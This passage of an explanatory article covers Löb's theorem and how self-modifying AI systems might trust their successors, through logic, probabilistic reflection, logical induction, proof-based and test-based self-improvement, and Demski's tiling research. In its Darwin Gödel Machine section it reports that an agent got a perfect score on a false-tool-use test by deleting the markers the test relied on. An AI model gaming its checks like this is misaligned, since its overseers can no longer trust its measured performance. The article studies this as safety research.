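Earlier programs of this kind cooperated only with exact copies of themselves, so an extra comment in the other program's code would make them defect. Critch's result also covers pairs of different programs, provided that each cooperates whenever it finds a suitable proof that the other will. Two tunnel robots from different builders could reach an agreement this way even if neither builder had proved the other's theory sound. But the robots can prove only that they will cooperate, which their own decisions make true, and not facts that are independent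 of those decisions, such as whether a prop is strong enough to hold the roof.

### Arithmetic without guaranteed products

In work published in 2001, the logician Dan Willard weakened arithmetic to get consistent theories that prove their own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem does not apply to them because they do not contain PA, or even prove that any two numbers have a product.

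Willard's theories use subtraction and division as their basic operations in place of addition and multiplication. Neither operation gives a result larger than the number it starts with. The theories can still express 2 × 6 = 12 as a fact about dividing 12 by 6, and they can confirm such facts for particular numbers. But they cannot prove that every two numbers have a product.

This matters because the codes of proofs are large numbers. With an efficient code, doubling the number of symbols in a proof roughly doubles the number of digits in its code, which roughly squares the code. D2 and D3 both state that if certain proofs exist, so does a longer one. PA can prove these conditions because it can prove that the larger codes exist. A theory that cannot prove that every number has a square has no general way to prove that they do, because it cannot rule out that the numbers end before the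 code of the longer proof.

Willard's theories prove their own consistency in a single line because he adds it as an axiom. The axiom states that no contradiction follows from the theory's axioms, including this one. By Gödel's theorem, adding such an axiom to PA would make PA inconsistent. Willard's achievement was to show, from outside his weaker theories, that they remain consistent when the axiom is added.

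He also had to restrict what counts as a proof. If one of his theories proves that any two numbers have a sum, it can prove its own consistency only for proofs in a special format, in which a reasoner can't prove a lemma once and reuse it. To prove its consistency for ordinary proofs, the theory has to give up even the claim that sums always exist.

A builder and a robot could share one of these theories, and the builder would then have a proof of Con(R). The robot could work out that 40 props carrying 25 tonnes each support 1,000 tonnes, but it could not assume in advance that multiplying the number of props by the load on each always gives a total. Con(R) is also less useful to this builder than to a PA builder. A PA builder can prove that R would refute by calculation any wrong answer in the register game, so it can use consistency to trust the robot's answer. A builder with a weaker theory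 cannot always prove that such a refutation exists, because the refutation's code may be too large.

Willard's theories also do not prove the full soundness schema. To see why, let N be a sentence that R proves equivalent to "R does not prove N", and suppose R proves its own soundness schema.

1. The schema gives □_R N → N. Since N is equivalent to "not □_R N", R proves that if N is provable, it is not provable. So R proves "not □_R N".
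2. This is equivalent to N, so R proves N.
3. By D1, R also proves □_R N, which contradicts step 1.

Richard Montague published an argument of this form in 1963 that uses only the diagonal lemma and D1. Löb's proof also needs D2 and D3 because it starts from trust in the proofs of a single sentence φ, whereas the full schema covers N too. Weakening D2 or D3 therefore doesn't help a builder that wants to satisfy both demands in full.

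### Agents that don't know what they believe

In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) deliberately gives up D3. He works on the logic of knowledge and belief, which philosophers and game theorists use to model rational agents. Bel φ means "the agent believes φ". The standard logic of belief assumes that the agent believes every theorem, believes the consequences of its beliefs, and, whenever it believes φ, also believes that it believes φ. These assumptions are D1, D2 and D3 with belief in place of provability, and logicians call the third positive introspection.

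The standard logic also assumes that the agent never believes a contradiction (if Bel ⊥, then ⊥). By the first assumption, the agent believes this too. If it can reason about sentences that refer to themselves, Löb's theorem applies to its beliefs, and the agent believes ⊥. The standard logic of knowledge fails more directly, because it assumes that whatever the agent knows is true. Ahrenbach shows that several well-known systems "crash" for agents that can reason about self-referential sentences.

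He drops positive introspection for both knowledge and belief, so the agent may believe that prop 7 is cracked without believing that it believes this. To keep belief connected to knowledge, he adds a condition called reasonable belief, under which an agent that believes φ does not also believe that it fails to know φ. A stronger condition, that the agent believes it knows whatever it believes, would bring back positive introspection and, with it, Löb's theorem.

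The resulting agent can believe that its own beliefs are consistent, an advantage over PA, which cannot prove Con(PA). But Ahrenbach keeps the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true and the rule that it knows every theorem. Montague's argument needs only these and the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence". If the agent knew the sentence, it would be true, so the agent would not know it. The agent therefore does not know it. This proves the sentence, so by the rule the agent does know it. Ahrenbach insists that a logic for human-like agents must allow sentences of this kind. His treatment of knowledge is then contradictory, even though Löb's theorem no longer follows from the three conditions. The argument does not apply to his treatment of belief, which does not assume that beliefs are true.

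Dropping D3 makes sense for people, who often fail to notice what they believe. A robot whose beliefs are theorems of PA cannot drop it, because D3 holds for every theory that contains PA. Ahrenbach therefore recommends his logics for agents that deal with an uncertain world and considers Critch's approach the natural one for agents that deal with proofs.

### A probability for a sentence about itself

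Reasoners that assign probabilities to sentences have more options, because they need not simply accept or reject each sentence. At the 2012 workshop, Christiano proposed looking for probabilities that can describe themselves. The result was a paper by the workshop's four participants. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced it as a loophole in Alfred Tarski's theorem that no consistent theory of the relevant kind can define truth for its own sentences.

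Let P(φ) be the probability that the agent assigns to φ. The agent's language has a symbol for P, so it can also assign probabilities to sentences about P. The paper's reflection principle states that for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

In words, if the agent's probability for φ lies strictly between a and b, the agent is certain that it does.

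*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* tests this on the sentence W, "you assign this sentence a probability of less than 30 per cent". There are three cases.

- Suppose P(W) is below 0.3, say 0.29. It then lies strictly between 0.28 and 0.3, so the agent is certain that P(W) < 0.3. But this is what W states, so the agent is certain of W, and P(W) is 1 instead of 0.29.
- Suppose P(W) is above 0.3, say 0.31. It lies strictly between 0.3 and 0.32, so the agent is certain that W is false, and P(W) is 0 instead of 0.31.
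- Suppose P(W) is exactly 0.3. No interval that starts or ends at 0.3 contains 0.3, because the intervals exclude their endpoints. The agent is certain that P(W) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and between any closer bounds on either side, but the principle does not tell it whether P(W) is below 0.3. It can give this a probability of 0.3, which is the probability it was supposed to give W.

If the intervals included their endpoints, the third case would fail as well, because the agent would be certain that P(W) is at least 0.3 and therefore that W is false. The only drawback of open intervals is that the agent can't know its own probabilities exactly, though it can know them as precisely as it likes. A participant in the comments was happy to accept this, because programmers don't rely on exact comparisons of decimal numbers either.

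The principle also works in reverse, so the agent is never badly wrong about its own probabilities. If it gives any positive probability to the claim that P(φ) lies between a and b, endpoints included, then P(φ) does lie in that range.

A different treatment, *How to express self-referential probability*, adapts a construction by the philosopher Saul Kripke. It keeps exact self-knowledge but gives up definite probabilities, so for some sentences the agent can say only that the probability is somewhere from 0 to 1.

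### What the reflection principle leaves open

The 2013 proof uses a fixed-point theorem to show that suitable probabilities exist, but it gives no way to compute them. When Yudkowsky announced the result, he said that nobody had yet worked through an example of a self-modifying agent that uses it, and that the Löbian obstacle was not resolved.

The reflection principle also permits very different beliefs about the same sentence. Take the opposite of W, the sentence H, "you assign this sentence a probability of at least 30 per cent". If P(H) is 1, the agent is certain that P(H) is above 0.3, so it is certain of H. If P(H) is 0, the agent is certain that P(H) is below 0.3, so it is certain that H is false. Both values satisfy the principle, so the principle alone does not determine P(H). Löb's theorem settled Henkin's similar question about provability, and qmaurmann (2014), in *Meditations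 on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, set out to prove a probabilistic version of the theorem to analyse a sentence of this type.

This freedom can lead to bad decisions. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* imagined an agent that chooses between two actions. Let G be the sentence "The agent assigns G a probability below 0.1", so P(G) is 0.1. Action 1 pays 10 dollars if G is false and nothing if G is true, so it should pay 9 dollars on average. Action 2 always pays 5 dollars. But the agent can satisfy the reflection principle while being certain that it will choose action 2 and believing that G would probably be true if it chose action 1. Action 1 then looks worth less than 5 dollars, so the agent chooses action 2, as it expected.

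The principle does not prevent this because it constrains the agent's overall beliefs, not its beliefs given an action it will not take. Another commenter had run into similar problems and thought the principle was too weak to constrain such decisions much. He also explained that it is hard to strengthen because, if the agent had fully coherent beliefs about a world where it picks the worse action, that action would have to look best in that world.

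### Trading in sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) addresses the missing computation. A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to sentences on day 1, day 2 and so on, while a separate process gradually lists the theorems of a theory such as PA. The probabilities are treated as prices. A share in φ pays 1 dollar if φ turns out to be true, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 0.7. The prices must not allow any efficient trading strategy to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the inductor kept underpricing some easily recognisable class of theorems, a strategy could make such profits by buying shares in them. The inductor therefore learns to give these theorems high probabilities, often long before they are listed.

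This makes self-reference fairly harmless. For each day n, let W now state that the inductor will give W a probability below 0.3 on that day. If the price is below 30 cents, traders can profit by buying, because the share will pay 1 dollar. If the price is above 30 cents, they can profit by selling. As n grows, the price on day n approaches 30 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can predict which side of 30 cents it will fall on.

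An inductor also comes to trust PA. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability that the inductor assigns on day n to the claim that PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols approaches 1 as n grows. PA would need astronomically long proofs to establish some of these claims, but the inductor comes to believe them by induction from experience. If stronger theories such as ZFC are consistent, it learns to trust their short proofs in the same way. It also soon learns to distrust inconsistent theories that can be described efficiently, even if the shortest proof of a contradiction is very long.

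But the probability it assigns to PA's consistency, meaning that no PA proof of any length reaches a contradiction, converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because PA can neither prove nor disprove that statement.

### Trusting tomorrow's probabilities

A builder wants to know whether a reasoner can trust what it will believe after more thought. One natural requirement is that the reasoner's current probability for φ equals the probability it expects, on average, to assign later. Logical inductors satisfy this requirement in the long run, but meeting it does not guarantee trust. A reasoner might give φ a probability of 0.5 and expect to become certain of φ in exactly the cases where φ is false. Its expected future probability is still 0.5, but it has no trust in its future self. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the work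 on logical inductors, makes this point before stating the stronger property.

The stronger property is the self-trust theorem. Take a list of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on that a program can write out efficiently, and let f(n) be a later day than n, which a program can compute in a reasonable time. Choose a threshold pₙ for each day, which may depend continuously on the prices so far, and a small positive margin δₙ. Two further quantities depend on facts that the inductor may not know on day n:

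- Tₙ is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false.
- Cₙ measures whether the inductor will be confident on day f(n). It is 0 if the later probability of φₙ is at most pₙ, and 1 if it is above pₙ + δₙ. In between, it rises in a straight line from 0 to 1.

Write Eₙ for the value the inductor expects on day n. The theorem states that

Eₙ(Tₙ × Cₙ) ≥ pₙ × Eₙ(Cₙ) − eₙ,

where the error eₙ approaches 0 as n grows.

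Suppose that φₙ is "this prop will hold", that pₙ is 0.95, and that the inductor assigns a 40 per cent probability to later being clearly more than 95 per cent confident in φₙ. Then today it assigns a probability of at least about 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38 to both that the prop will hold and that the inductor will later be this confident. So if it learned today that it would be this confident later, it would assign φₙ a probability of at least about 0.95, even if φₙ now seems unlikely.

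The margin δₙ has the same purpose as the open intervals of 2013. Let φₙ state that the inductor will give φₙ a probability below 0.5 on day f(n). If the inductor learned that this later probability was at least 0.5, φₙ would have to be false, and the inductor should assign it a probability of 0, however high the later probability is. A theorem with a sharp threshold would therefore be false for φₙ. With a gradual threshold, the inductor learns only that the later probability is very close to 0.5, and it assigns φₙ a probability of about 0.5.

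This comes closer to what the builder originally wanted than anything PA can prove about itself. The inductor trusts a later version of itself that has processed more theorems and run for longer, and this trust doesn't require moving to a weaker theory. Unlike the 2013 probabilities, its beliefs are also computable, although the published construction finds its prices by brute-force search, which is far too slow for a real robot.

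The theorem is a much weaker guarantee about actions than a proof of soundness. It describes what happens as n grows, without giving a day by which the error becomes small. An inductor can be badly wrong on any finite number of days, and a robot could bring down the roof on any one of them. The theorem may also guarantee nothing about rare events. If the inductor sees only a 0.1 per cent chance that it will be confident later, and the error is still 1 per cent, the right-hand side of the inequality is negative, so the inequality gives no useful bound. Even perfect trust at a threshold of 0.99 would leave a 1 per cent risk each time, and such risks accumulate over many decisions, which was Yudkowsky's reason for wanting proofs.

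The theorem also covers only the inductor's own later beliefs, not those of a robot that runs a different program. It does not show that the robot will use its beliefs well. The car that took the slow route, for example, made a bad choice even though everything it had proved was true.

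## What the result does and does not mean for AI safety

In their 2013 draft, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that the Löbian obstacle defeats one natural way of keeping a self-modifying AI safe. They did not claim that it would stop anyone from building AI. The argument that the obstacle matters in practice has four premises.

1. A system that rewrites itself or builds successors may do so a great many times, and one bad change can spoil every later version.
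2. Each change therefore needs extremely reliable approval.
3. Proof is the most reliable form of approval we know.
4. The obvious rule for approval by proof rejects even trivial changes.

The second premise is very demanding. Suppose a system will change itself a billion times, and its designers want a 99 per cent chance that no change goes wrong. If the risks are independent, each change can carry a risk of at most about one in a hundred billion. To establish this by testing alone, the designers would need around 300 billion independent trials of each change without a failure. However, the calculation assumes that nobody can notice and reverse a bad change. A company that releases a few new versions a year, and can withdraw them, needs much less confidence in each one.

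Only the fourth premise follows from Löb's theorem. Suppose a tunnel robot can replace its slow routine for sorting a list of props with a faster one, and can prove that both routines produce the same list. Its rule still requires a proof that making the switch achieves the goal. Because the new version will act on its own proofs, the robot must also prove that their conclusions are true. Trusting only proofs about safety doesn't help, because the robot would then approve every action it considers.

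Löb's theorem affects every change that leaves the robot's mathematics unchanged, including changes that any programmer would quickly approve. This differs from the familiar limit that no program can answer every question about other programs. Under that limit, a robot that can't prove a safe change is safe loses one improvement and can look for another.

### Systems that learn instead of proving

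In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard rejects the third premise. He points out that AI made its recent progress after researchers turned from logic to statistical learning. He argues that requiring logical certainty makes an agent too inefficient to behave intelligently. He also considers such certainty an illusion when a proof is about the outside world. An agent has to assume some initial probabilities to predict what it will observe, and it has to assume that its memory is reliable even to find a pattern in past observations. A proof that a prop will hold is therefore no more certain than these assumptions.

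The builder wanted a guarantee only for the robot's reasoning, not for its premises about rock, but Hibbard's point makes even that guarantee less valuable. If sensor errors mislead the robot in one of every thousand decisions, reducing the risk from faulty reasoning to one in a hundred billion barely makes the tunnel safer.

Hibbard also proposes a way round the theorem. The universe can hold only a limited amount of information, which he puts at no more than 10¹²⁴ bits over the next trillion years, so an agent can describe its successor and their surroundings in a theory about finitely many objects. Such a theory can't express its own consistency in the usual way, because the usual statement of consistency covers proofs of every length and a finite world has room for only some of them, so Gödel's second incompleteness theorem doesn't apply to it.

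This is correct, but the builder still has to establish that the robot's conclusions are true of this finite world. Checking every possibility would settle this in principle, but Hibbard accepts that no real agent could do so. The problem becomes one of size, as it did for robots with a fixed limit on proof length.

Soares (2016), defending MIRI's research in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agrees that practical advanced AI will almost certainly not run on logic. He denies that MIRI's goal was to build AI out of theorem provers. He uses logic to study how a reasoner should think about computations it can't finish, including its own, because logic is the best tool mathematicians have for stating claims such as "this program outputs 7".

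He also answers the objection that real agents will use rules of thumb. He argues that a rule of thumb probably won't work well if it approximates a method that wouldn't work, and adds that self-reference also causes trouble outside logic. That is a good reason to study the ideal case, but his comments contain no example of a learned system that fails in this way. A rule of thumb may also avoid the difficulty because it does not approximate proof.

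### Choosing changes that are easy to check

In an online debate in 2013, a critic who had worked on program verification argued that MIRI's method was needlessly naive, because a program that modifies itself can choose modifications that are easy to check.

In his example, such a check would divide all possible states of the world into a finite number of regions and draw an arrow from one region to another whenever some state in the first could lead to some state in the second. If no path of arrows leads from the present region to a disaster, no disaster can happen. Some paths may be impossible in reality, so the check will reject some safe changes, but it will never accept a dangerous one. Löb's theorem is irrelevant here because the check follows what the new program does and does not evaluate whether its proofs are sound.

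A MIRI researcher replied that this works only if the checker can follow the new program's behaviour. In a line of a million AIs, each designing the next, the first cannot analyse the last, which a far more intelligent system will have designed on principles the first does not understand. The first AI has to reason that the last will be safe because every AI in the line approves only safe successors. Löb's theorem makes this kind of general trust difficult. The researcher also pointed out that the critic was relying on this trust himself, since he expected an AI that accepts only proven changes to stay safe because whatever it proves safe is safe.

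The critic mainly objected that the argument for studying Löb's theorem was very abstract. He asked for concrete examples, and said that the ones he knew from AI and program verification supported the opposite conclusion. The researcher could offer toy models of agents that reason in logic, but not a realistic self-modifying AI, because nobody knew how to write one.

The critic had the better argument about ordinary software, whose parts behave in ways engineers can describe. The reply matters if designers let an AI redesign the part that approves its changes, which they can refuse to do.

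Suppose every command to the robot's motors has to pass through a checker that people have examined and that no later version of the robot can alter. The robot can then rewrite its planner repeatedly, and nobody has to trust the new planner, because the checker will examine every command it proposes. Fallenstein and Soares use a similar arrangement for the suggester in their design. The robot's designers still have to trust the checker, but they do so only once and from outside the robot's theory.

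The drawback of this solution, which Yudkowsky noted in 2004, is that a system with a permanently fixed part is not fully self-modifying. It cannot adopt a checker that uses stronger mathematics, and the designers' judgement does not cover a new robot whose motors bypass the checker. Another participant in the debate asked whether an AI with a module that vetoes any dangerous action could still improve itself, and was told that it would be safe but unable to improve in effective ways. That answer seems too pessimistic about changes such as a faster sorting routine, which a checker can compare directly with the old one. Giving up the remaining changes would be reasonable for many machines.

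### People trust themselves without proof

People make plans that depend on their own later judgement without first proving a soundness schema. This suggests that a different kind of reasoner might not have the self-trust problem.

The MIRI researcher did not think that Löb's theorem applies to ordinary human reasoning, but he doubted that such reasoning is reliable enough. In his thought experiment, a careful person's brain is copied into a computer, and the copy edits itself billions of times to become more intelligent while trying to keep its values. He expected that a copy relying on ordinary judgement would either end up with very different values or stop functioning, unless it noticed the danger and gave up most of the edits. He knew of no way to reach the necessary confidence except by formal proof.

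The critic thought it likely that some form of reasoning is close enough to ours to avoid Löb's theorem and still safe enough for repeated self-modification. The researcher thought this possible but not very likely, and asked how anyone would find it. Soares later moved towards the critic's view. He agreed that principled probabilistic reasoning would most likely avoid the problem, partly because people more or less manage to trust themselves. Logical inductors partly confirmed this, since they come to trust their later beliefs, though only in the long run.

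### The reviews of 2016

The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy asked outside experts and its own technical advisers to assess three MIRI papers while it was deciding whether to fund the institute. It published the results in 2016 as *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda*. Three reviewers assessed one of the papers, Fallenstein and Kumar's on the HOL4 implementation.

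The external reviewer knew of no earlier system that supported an arbitrarily deep tower of such reasoning in a general-purpose logic on a computer, and estimated that only about 20 people had the background to start a project like this immediately. But the paper did not apply the method to a self-updating program, and it apparently lacked a working proof checker inside HOL, which such a program would need. The reviewer judged the project high-risk and high-reward, and recommended a follow-up built around one specific piece of software.

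The first internal reviewer called the paper a meaningful step forward but doubted that the obstacle was real. The reviewer thought the obstacle probably does not arise for reasoners that use probabilities and judge their own reliability by the same kinds of evidence as people do. The reviewer also thought it unlikely, given the recent history of AI, that designers would understand their systems' reasoning well enough to prove much about it. Still, the reviewer wrote that anyone who thinks the question has an obvious answer has probably not seriously engaged with the argument in favour of the research, and rated the work about as promising as other proposals in AI safety.

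The second internal reviewer considered the paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but less promising than usual as safety research. They expected future agents to use logic only when it is useful. Even if theorem-proving agents did appear, the reviewer thought there were easier solutions. Designers could add enough reflection axioms for any finite number of generations, or divide the agent into modules and let it improve each one as long as the module kept certain weak properties.

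Soares replied that MIRI had tried a modular approach and quickly found that it didn't help. He conceded that finite towers help in a sense, but he had no actual arithmetical robots that needed a large amount of trust. He wanted to understand why the best existing models of abstract reasoning fail when applied to themselves, and finite towers don't explain that.

He believed the real disagreement was about two other questions. One is how hard it will be to make a smarter-than-human AI act in people's interests without a principled understanding of its reasoning. The other is whether basic research can influence which kind of advanced AI comes first. He was more pessimistic than the reviewers about the first and more optimistic about the second. Löb's theorem answers neither question, so a reader can accept the mathematics and still agree with the reviewers.

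The second paper, *Inductive Coherence*, was a forerunner of logical induction. One external reviewer did not find its results particularly interesting, because the algorithm is extremely slow and a user who stops it early has no assurance that its probabilities are close to their final values. Another wanted natural examples in which the algorithm gives sensible probabilities and earlier methods do not. The internal reviewer objected that the paper describes what a system will do eventually, whereas safety depends on how a particular system behaves with limited computing time. This objection applies equally to the self-trust theorem for logical inductors.

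Soares agreed that the paper was not especially compelling on its own. He thought it was interesting alongside the third, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, because attempts to combine their advantages led to logical induction. Reviewers also criticized the third paper. One found gaps in its proofs, and MIRI then published clarifications. Another concluded that the paper added very little to existing knowledge.

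### Approval by proof: the Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is the standard design for a system that approves its own changes by proof. Hibbard describes its first program as having two parts. One deals with the environment and can use any method, including a learned one. The other searches for a replacement program and a proof that switching to it will yield more expected reward, up to some final time, than continuing to search. When it finds both, the machine switches.

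The proof must show that switching now is better than continuing to search, since the machine might find a still better replacement later. Schmidhuber could therefore prove that any switch the machine makes is globally optimal, meaning that it could not have done better by waiting. This guarantee depends on the machine's axioms being true. If the machine finds no such proof, the first part carries on as before.

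Moser and colleagues show that a machine of this kind must miss infinitely many improvements. Suppose an old program is worse than a new one because the old one runs forever on a certain input. A computer can list every provable replacement by going through all proofs in order, but no computer can list exactly the genuine improvements, because that would require recognising every program that runs forever. The provable replacements and the genuine improvements can therefore never be the same, however strong the proof system is.

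This incompleteness comes from undecidability, and a designer could accept it if enough improvements remained. Löb's theorem is more troublesome because, as Yudkowsky explained in 2004, the replacement will make its own later switches based on proofs, and the machine has to trust those proofs in advance.

### Approval by test: the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, introduced in 2025, keeps the idea of a program that rewrites its own code but drops the requirement of proof. It begins with a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write software. The system chooses an agent from its archive and has it modify its own code. It then tests the modified agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works. Old agents remain available, so a change that looks unhelpful can still lead to a better agent later. The underlying language model stays the same.

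The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers reported that its best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from about 14 to 31 per cent on Polyglot, which tests several programming languages. No proof search has produced comparable gains for a Gödel machine. But the developers also reported a failure that matters for safety. When they asked the system to reduce how often its agents falsely claimed to have used a tool, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect false claims.

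Löb's theorem does not restrict this method, since the system tests its successors by running them and never has to prove anything about them. But that is no reason to expect the method to be safe. A test only shows how an agent behaves on the tasks in the test, and this evidence is weaker if the agent can influence the test.

Other self-improving systems also rely on tests. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) sorts them by what they change: the instructions given to a language model, its stored memories and skills, its numerical weights, or the program code around it. The last kind includes STOP, which accepts a change to its code if performance on external benchmarks improves, and the Huxley Gödel Machine, which estimates how productive an agent's descendants will be. Zhang and colleagues conclude that practical systems have replaced the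 Gödel machine's guarantees with statistical approximations.

Moser and colleagues also judge that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own capacity to improve. Much of their evidence that self-improvement stalls comes from experiments published in 2023 and 2024, so it is weak evidence of what newer models can do. Their account of how developers approve changes is more relevant here. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, depends on external benchmarks and human-written criteria. *The AI Scientist*, an automated research system they also discuss, uses another kind of test. One language model proposes ideas and runs experiments, and an automated reviewer judges the results.

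### What an automatic test cannot guarantee

Moser and colleagues study tests of this kind in a simple mathematical setting. A gate is a program that receives the code of an old agent and of a proposed replacement, always finishes, and answers "accept" or "reject". An agent scores 1 if it outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 if it outputs anything else or never stops. The ideal gate accepts a replacement exactly when it scores higher than the old agent.

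No such gate exists. Let the old agent output 0, so that its score is 0. The replacement runs the gate on the old agent and on its own code, and then does the opposite of what the gate expects:

- If the gate accepts the replacement, it outputs 0. Its score is 0, and the gate has accepted something that is not an improvement.
- If the gate rejects the replacement, it outputs 1. Its score is 1, and the gate has missed an improvement.

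Kleene's recursion theorem, from the theory of computation, shows that a program can contain the instruction "run the gate on my own code." The paper's proof doesn't use Löb's theorem, and it applies to every gate, including gates that don't use proofs. As the paper acknowledges, the result is close to Rice's theorem, which shows that no program can decide any non-trivial question about what other programs compute.

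The paper extends the result to a search program that only has to find some improvement whenever a list of proposals contains one, because the list can include a proposal that reacts to the program's choice. The result also holds for a gate that tosses coins and may make mistakes up to a third of the time. If such a gate existed, a slower program could work through every sequence of tosses, calculate the exact chance of acceptance, and give the right answer every time, which the original result rules out. Hiding the gate's code makes a troublesome replacement harder to construct, but one still exists. The theorem does not cover a gate that asks a person, because a person is not a program of the required kind.

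If the gate only has to evaluate a fixed number of proposals, and only what the agents do within a fixed number of steps, it can run them all. The troublesome replacement then scores 0 and is harmless, because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes longer than the time limit. Fixed limits on proof length block Löb's argument in a similar way.

However, a time limit creates a different problem, because the gate can accept changes that make the agent solve fewer tasks. Suppose an agent solves all ten tasks on a test, but too slowly to finish any of them within the limit. Its measured score is 0, but its true score, which ignores the limit, is 10. A new version solves one task quickly, eight slowly and one not at all. The gate accepts the change because the measured score rises to 1, although the true score falls to 9. After five such changes, the agent solves five tasks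 quickly and fails the other five, so its true score has fallen to 5 even though its measured score rose at every step.

For current systems, this example is more worrying than the theorem. It requires only a test that leaves out part of what the designers care about, with no self-reference or attempt to deceive the gate. Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation from time to time with a larger time limit, which would reveal the loss in this case but not a loss unrelated to speed.

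### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Another recent result concerns people who trust an AI system, rather than an AI that approves its successor. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider a system that may answer a question or reply "don't know". They define three properties:

- The system is accurate if it never gives a false answer.
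- A group of people trusts it if they assume that it is accurate.
- It reasons at human level if, whenever a person can provably solve a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it.

No system can have all three properties. In the simplest version of the proof, the system answers questions about whether programs stop. One program queries the system about whether that program itself will stop. If the answer is that it will, the program runs forever. Otherwise, it stops at once.

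1. An accurate system cannot answer that the program stops, because the answer would make itself false.
2. The system therefore gives some other answer, and the program stops.
3. People who assume that the system is accurate can follow steps 1 and 2, so they can prove that the program stops.
4. The system can never give this answer, so it does not reason at human level.

The full proof also covers systems that use randomness or sometimes fail to finish. It again resembles the arguments of Gödel and Turing and doesn't use Löb's theorem, but it is closely related to the builder's problem. The people can solve the puzzle because they assume the system is accurate. If the system used the same assumption about itself to answer "this program stops", it would be wrong. Similarly, a builder can rely on the soundness of a weaker robot's theory, although the robot can't prove it.

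The result has a narrower practical meaning than the paper's title suggests. By this definition, a system that outperforms every human mathematician still falls short of human level if it cannot answer one question designed to make it fail. A person would also fail if asked a similar question about their own future answer. Panigrahy and Sharan say that weaker definitions could still be useful in practice and that their result does not rule them out. They also avoid the claim, associated with the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, that human reasoning can do something no machine can. Replacing proof with testing does not avoid the result, because it depends on what people assume about the system, however they justify that assumption.

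### Demski's work on tiling agents

Abram Demski has returned to the original question of when an agent will approve another agent like itself. He announced in August 2024 that he was leaving MIRI, and on 1 November he published his research programme in *Seeking Collaborators*. He asks when agents will keep safety-relevant properties if they can modify themselves and, more broadly, when one intelligence can trust another. Demski considers self-trust the main difficulty in preventing harmful self-modification. LessWrong also lists a lecture by him on tiling agents in January 2025.

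He wants to apply the theory to several relationships. It might show when AI systems will want to preserve each other's safety properties, and when people's trust in an AI system is justified. It could also describe corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, in terms of whether the AI would choose to interfere with human decisions.

Demski no longer looks for a solution to the self-trust problem through Löb's theorem. He expects results about probabilities to be strong enough, and he finds probabilistic solutions less suspicious than the special theories the logical approach requires. He also thinks an agent that maximises expected value is a better model than one that has to prove each action safe. He still thinks Löbian reasoning may be important for cooperation between agents.

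Demski, Hsia and Rapoport proved that an updateless agent, which judges its actions by the beliefs it had before it observed anything, never strictly prefers to modify itself. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, the proof assumes that the agent has coherent initial probabilities and is logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every logical consequence of what it knows. These assumptions avoid Löb's theorem, but they also remove most of the builder's problem, because a logically omniscient builder could work out everything its robot will conclude and would not need to trust it.

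*Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to replace omniscience with a condition that a learning agent could meet. It allows one of the theorem's other assumptions to fail by some amount, as long as the average failure shrinks towards zero as the agent learns. Like the self-trust theorem, a guarantee of this form allows serious mistakes early on.

Demski's current work starts from logical inductors. One inductor represents the progress of human science and philosophy, and a second the progress of AI, according to *Abram Demski*, a page from MATS, a research training programme where he is a mentor. He asks when the first should trust the second. An answer would extend the self-trust theorem to a builder and a robot that think differently.

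MATS says that if this research goes well, it should produce advice for AI engineering, including work on language models. Demski is also trying to guess that advice before the theory is finished, so researchers can look for ways to make systems like today's safer. He describes this project as more speculative.
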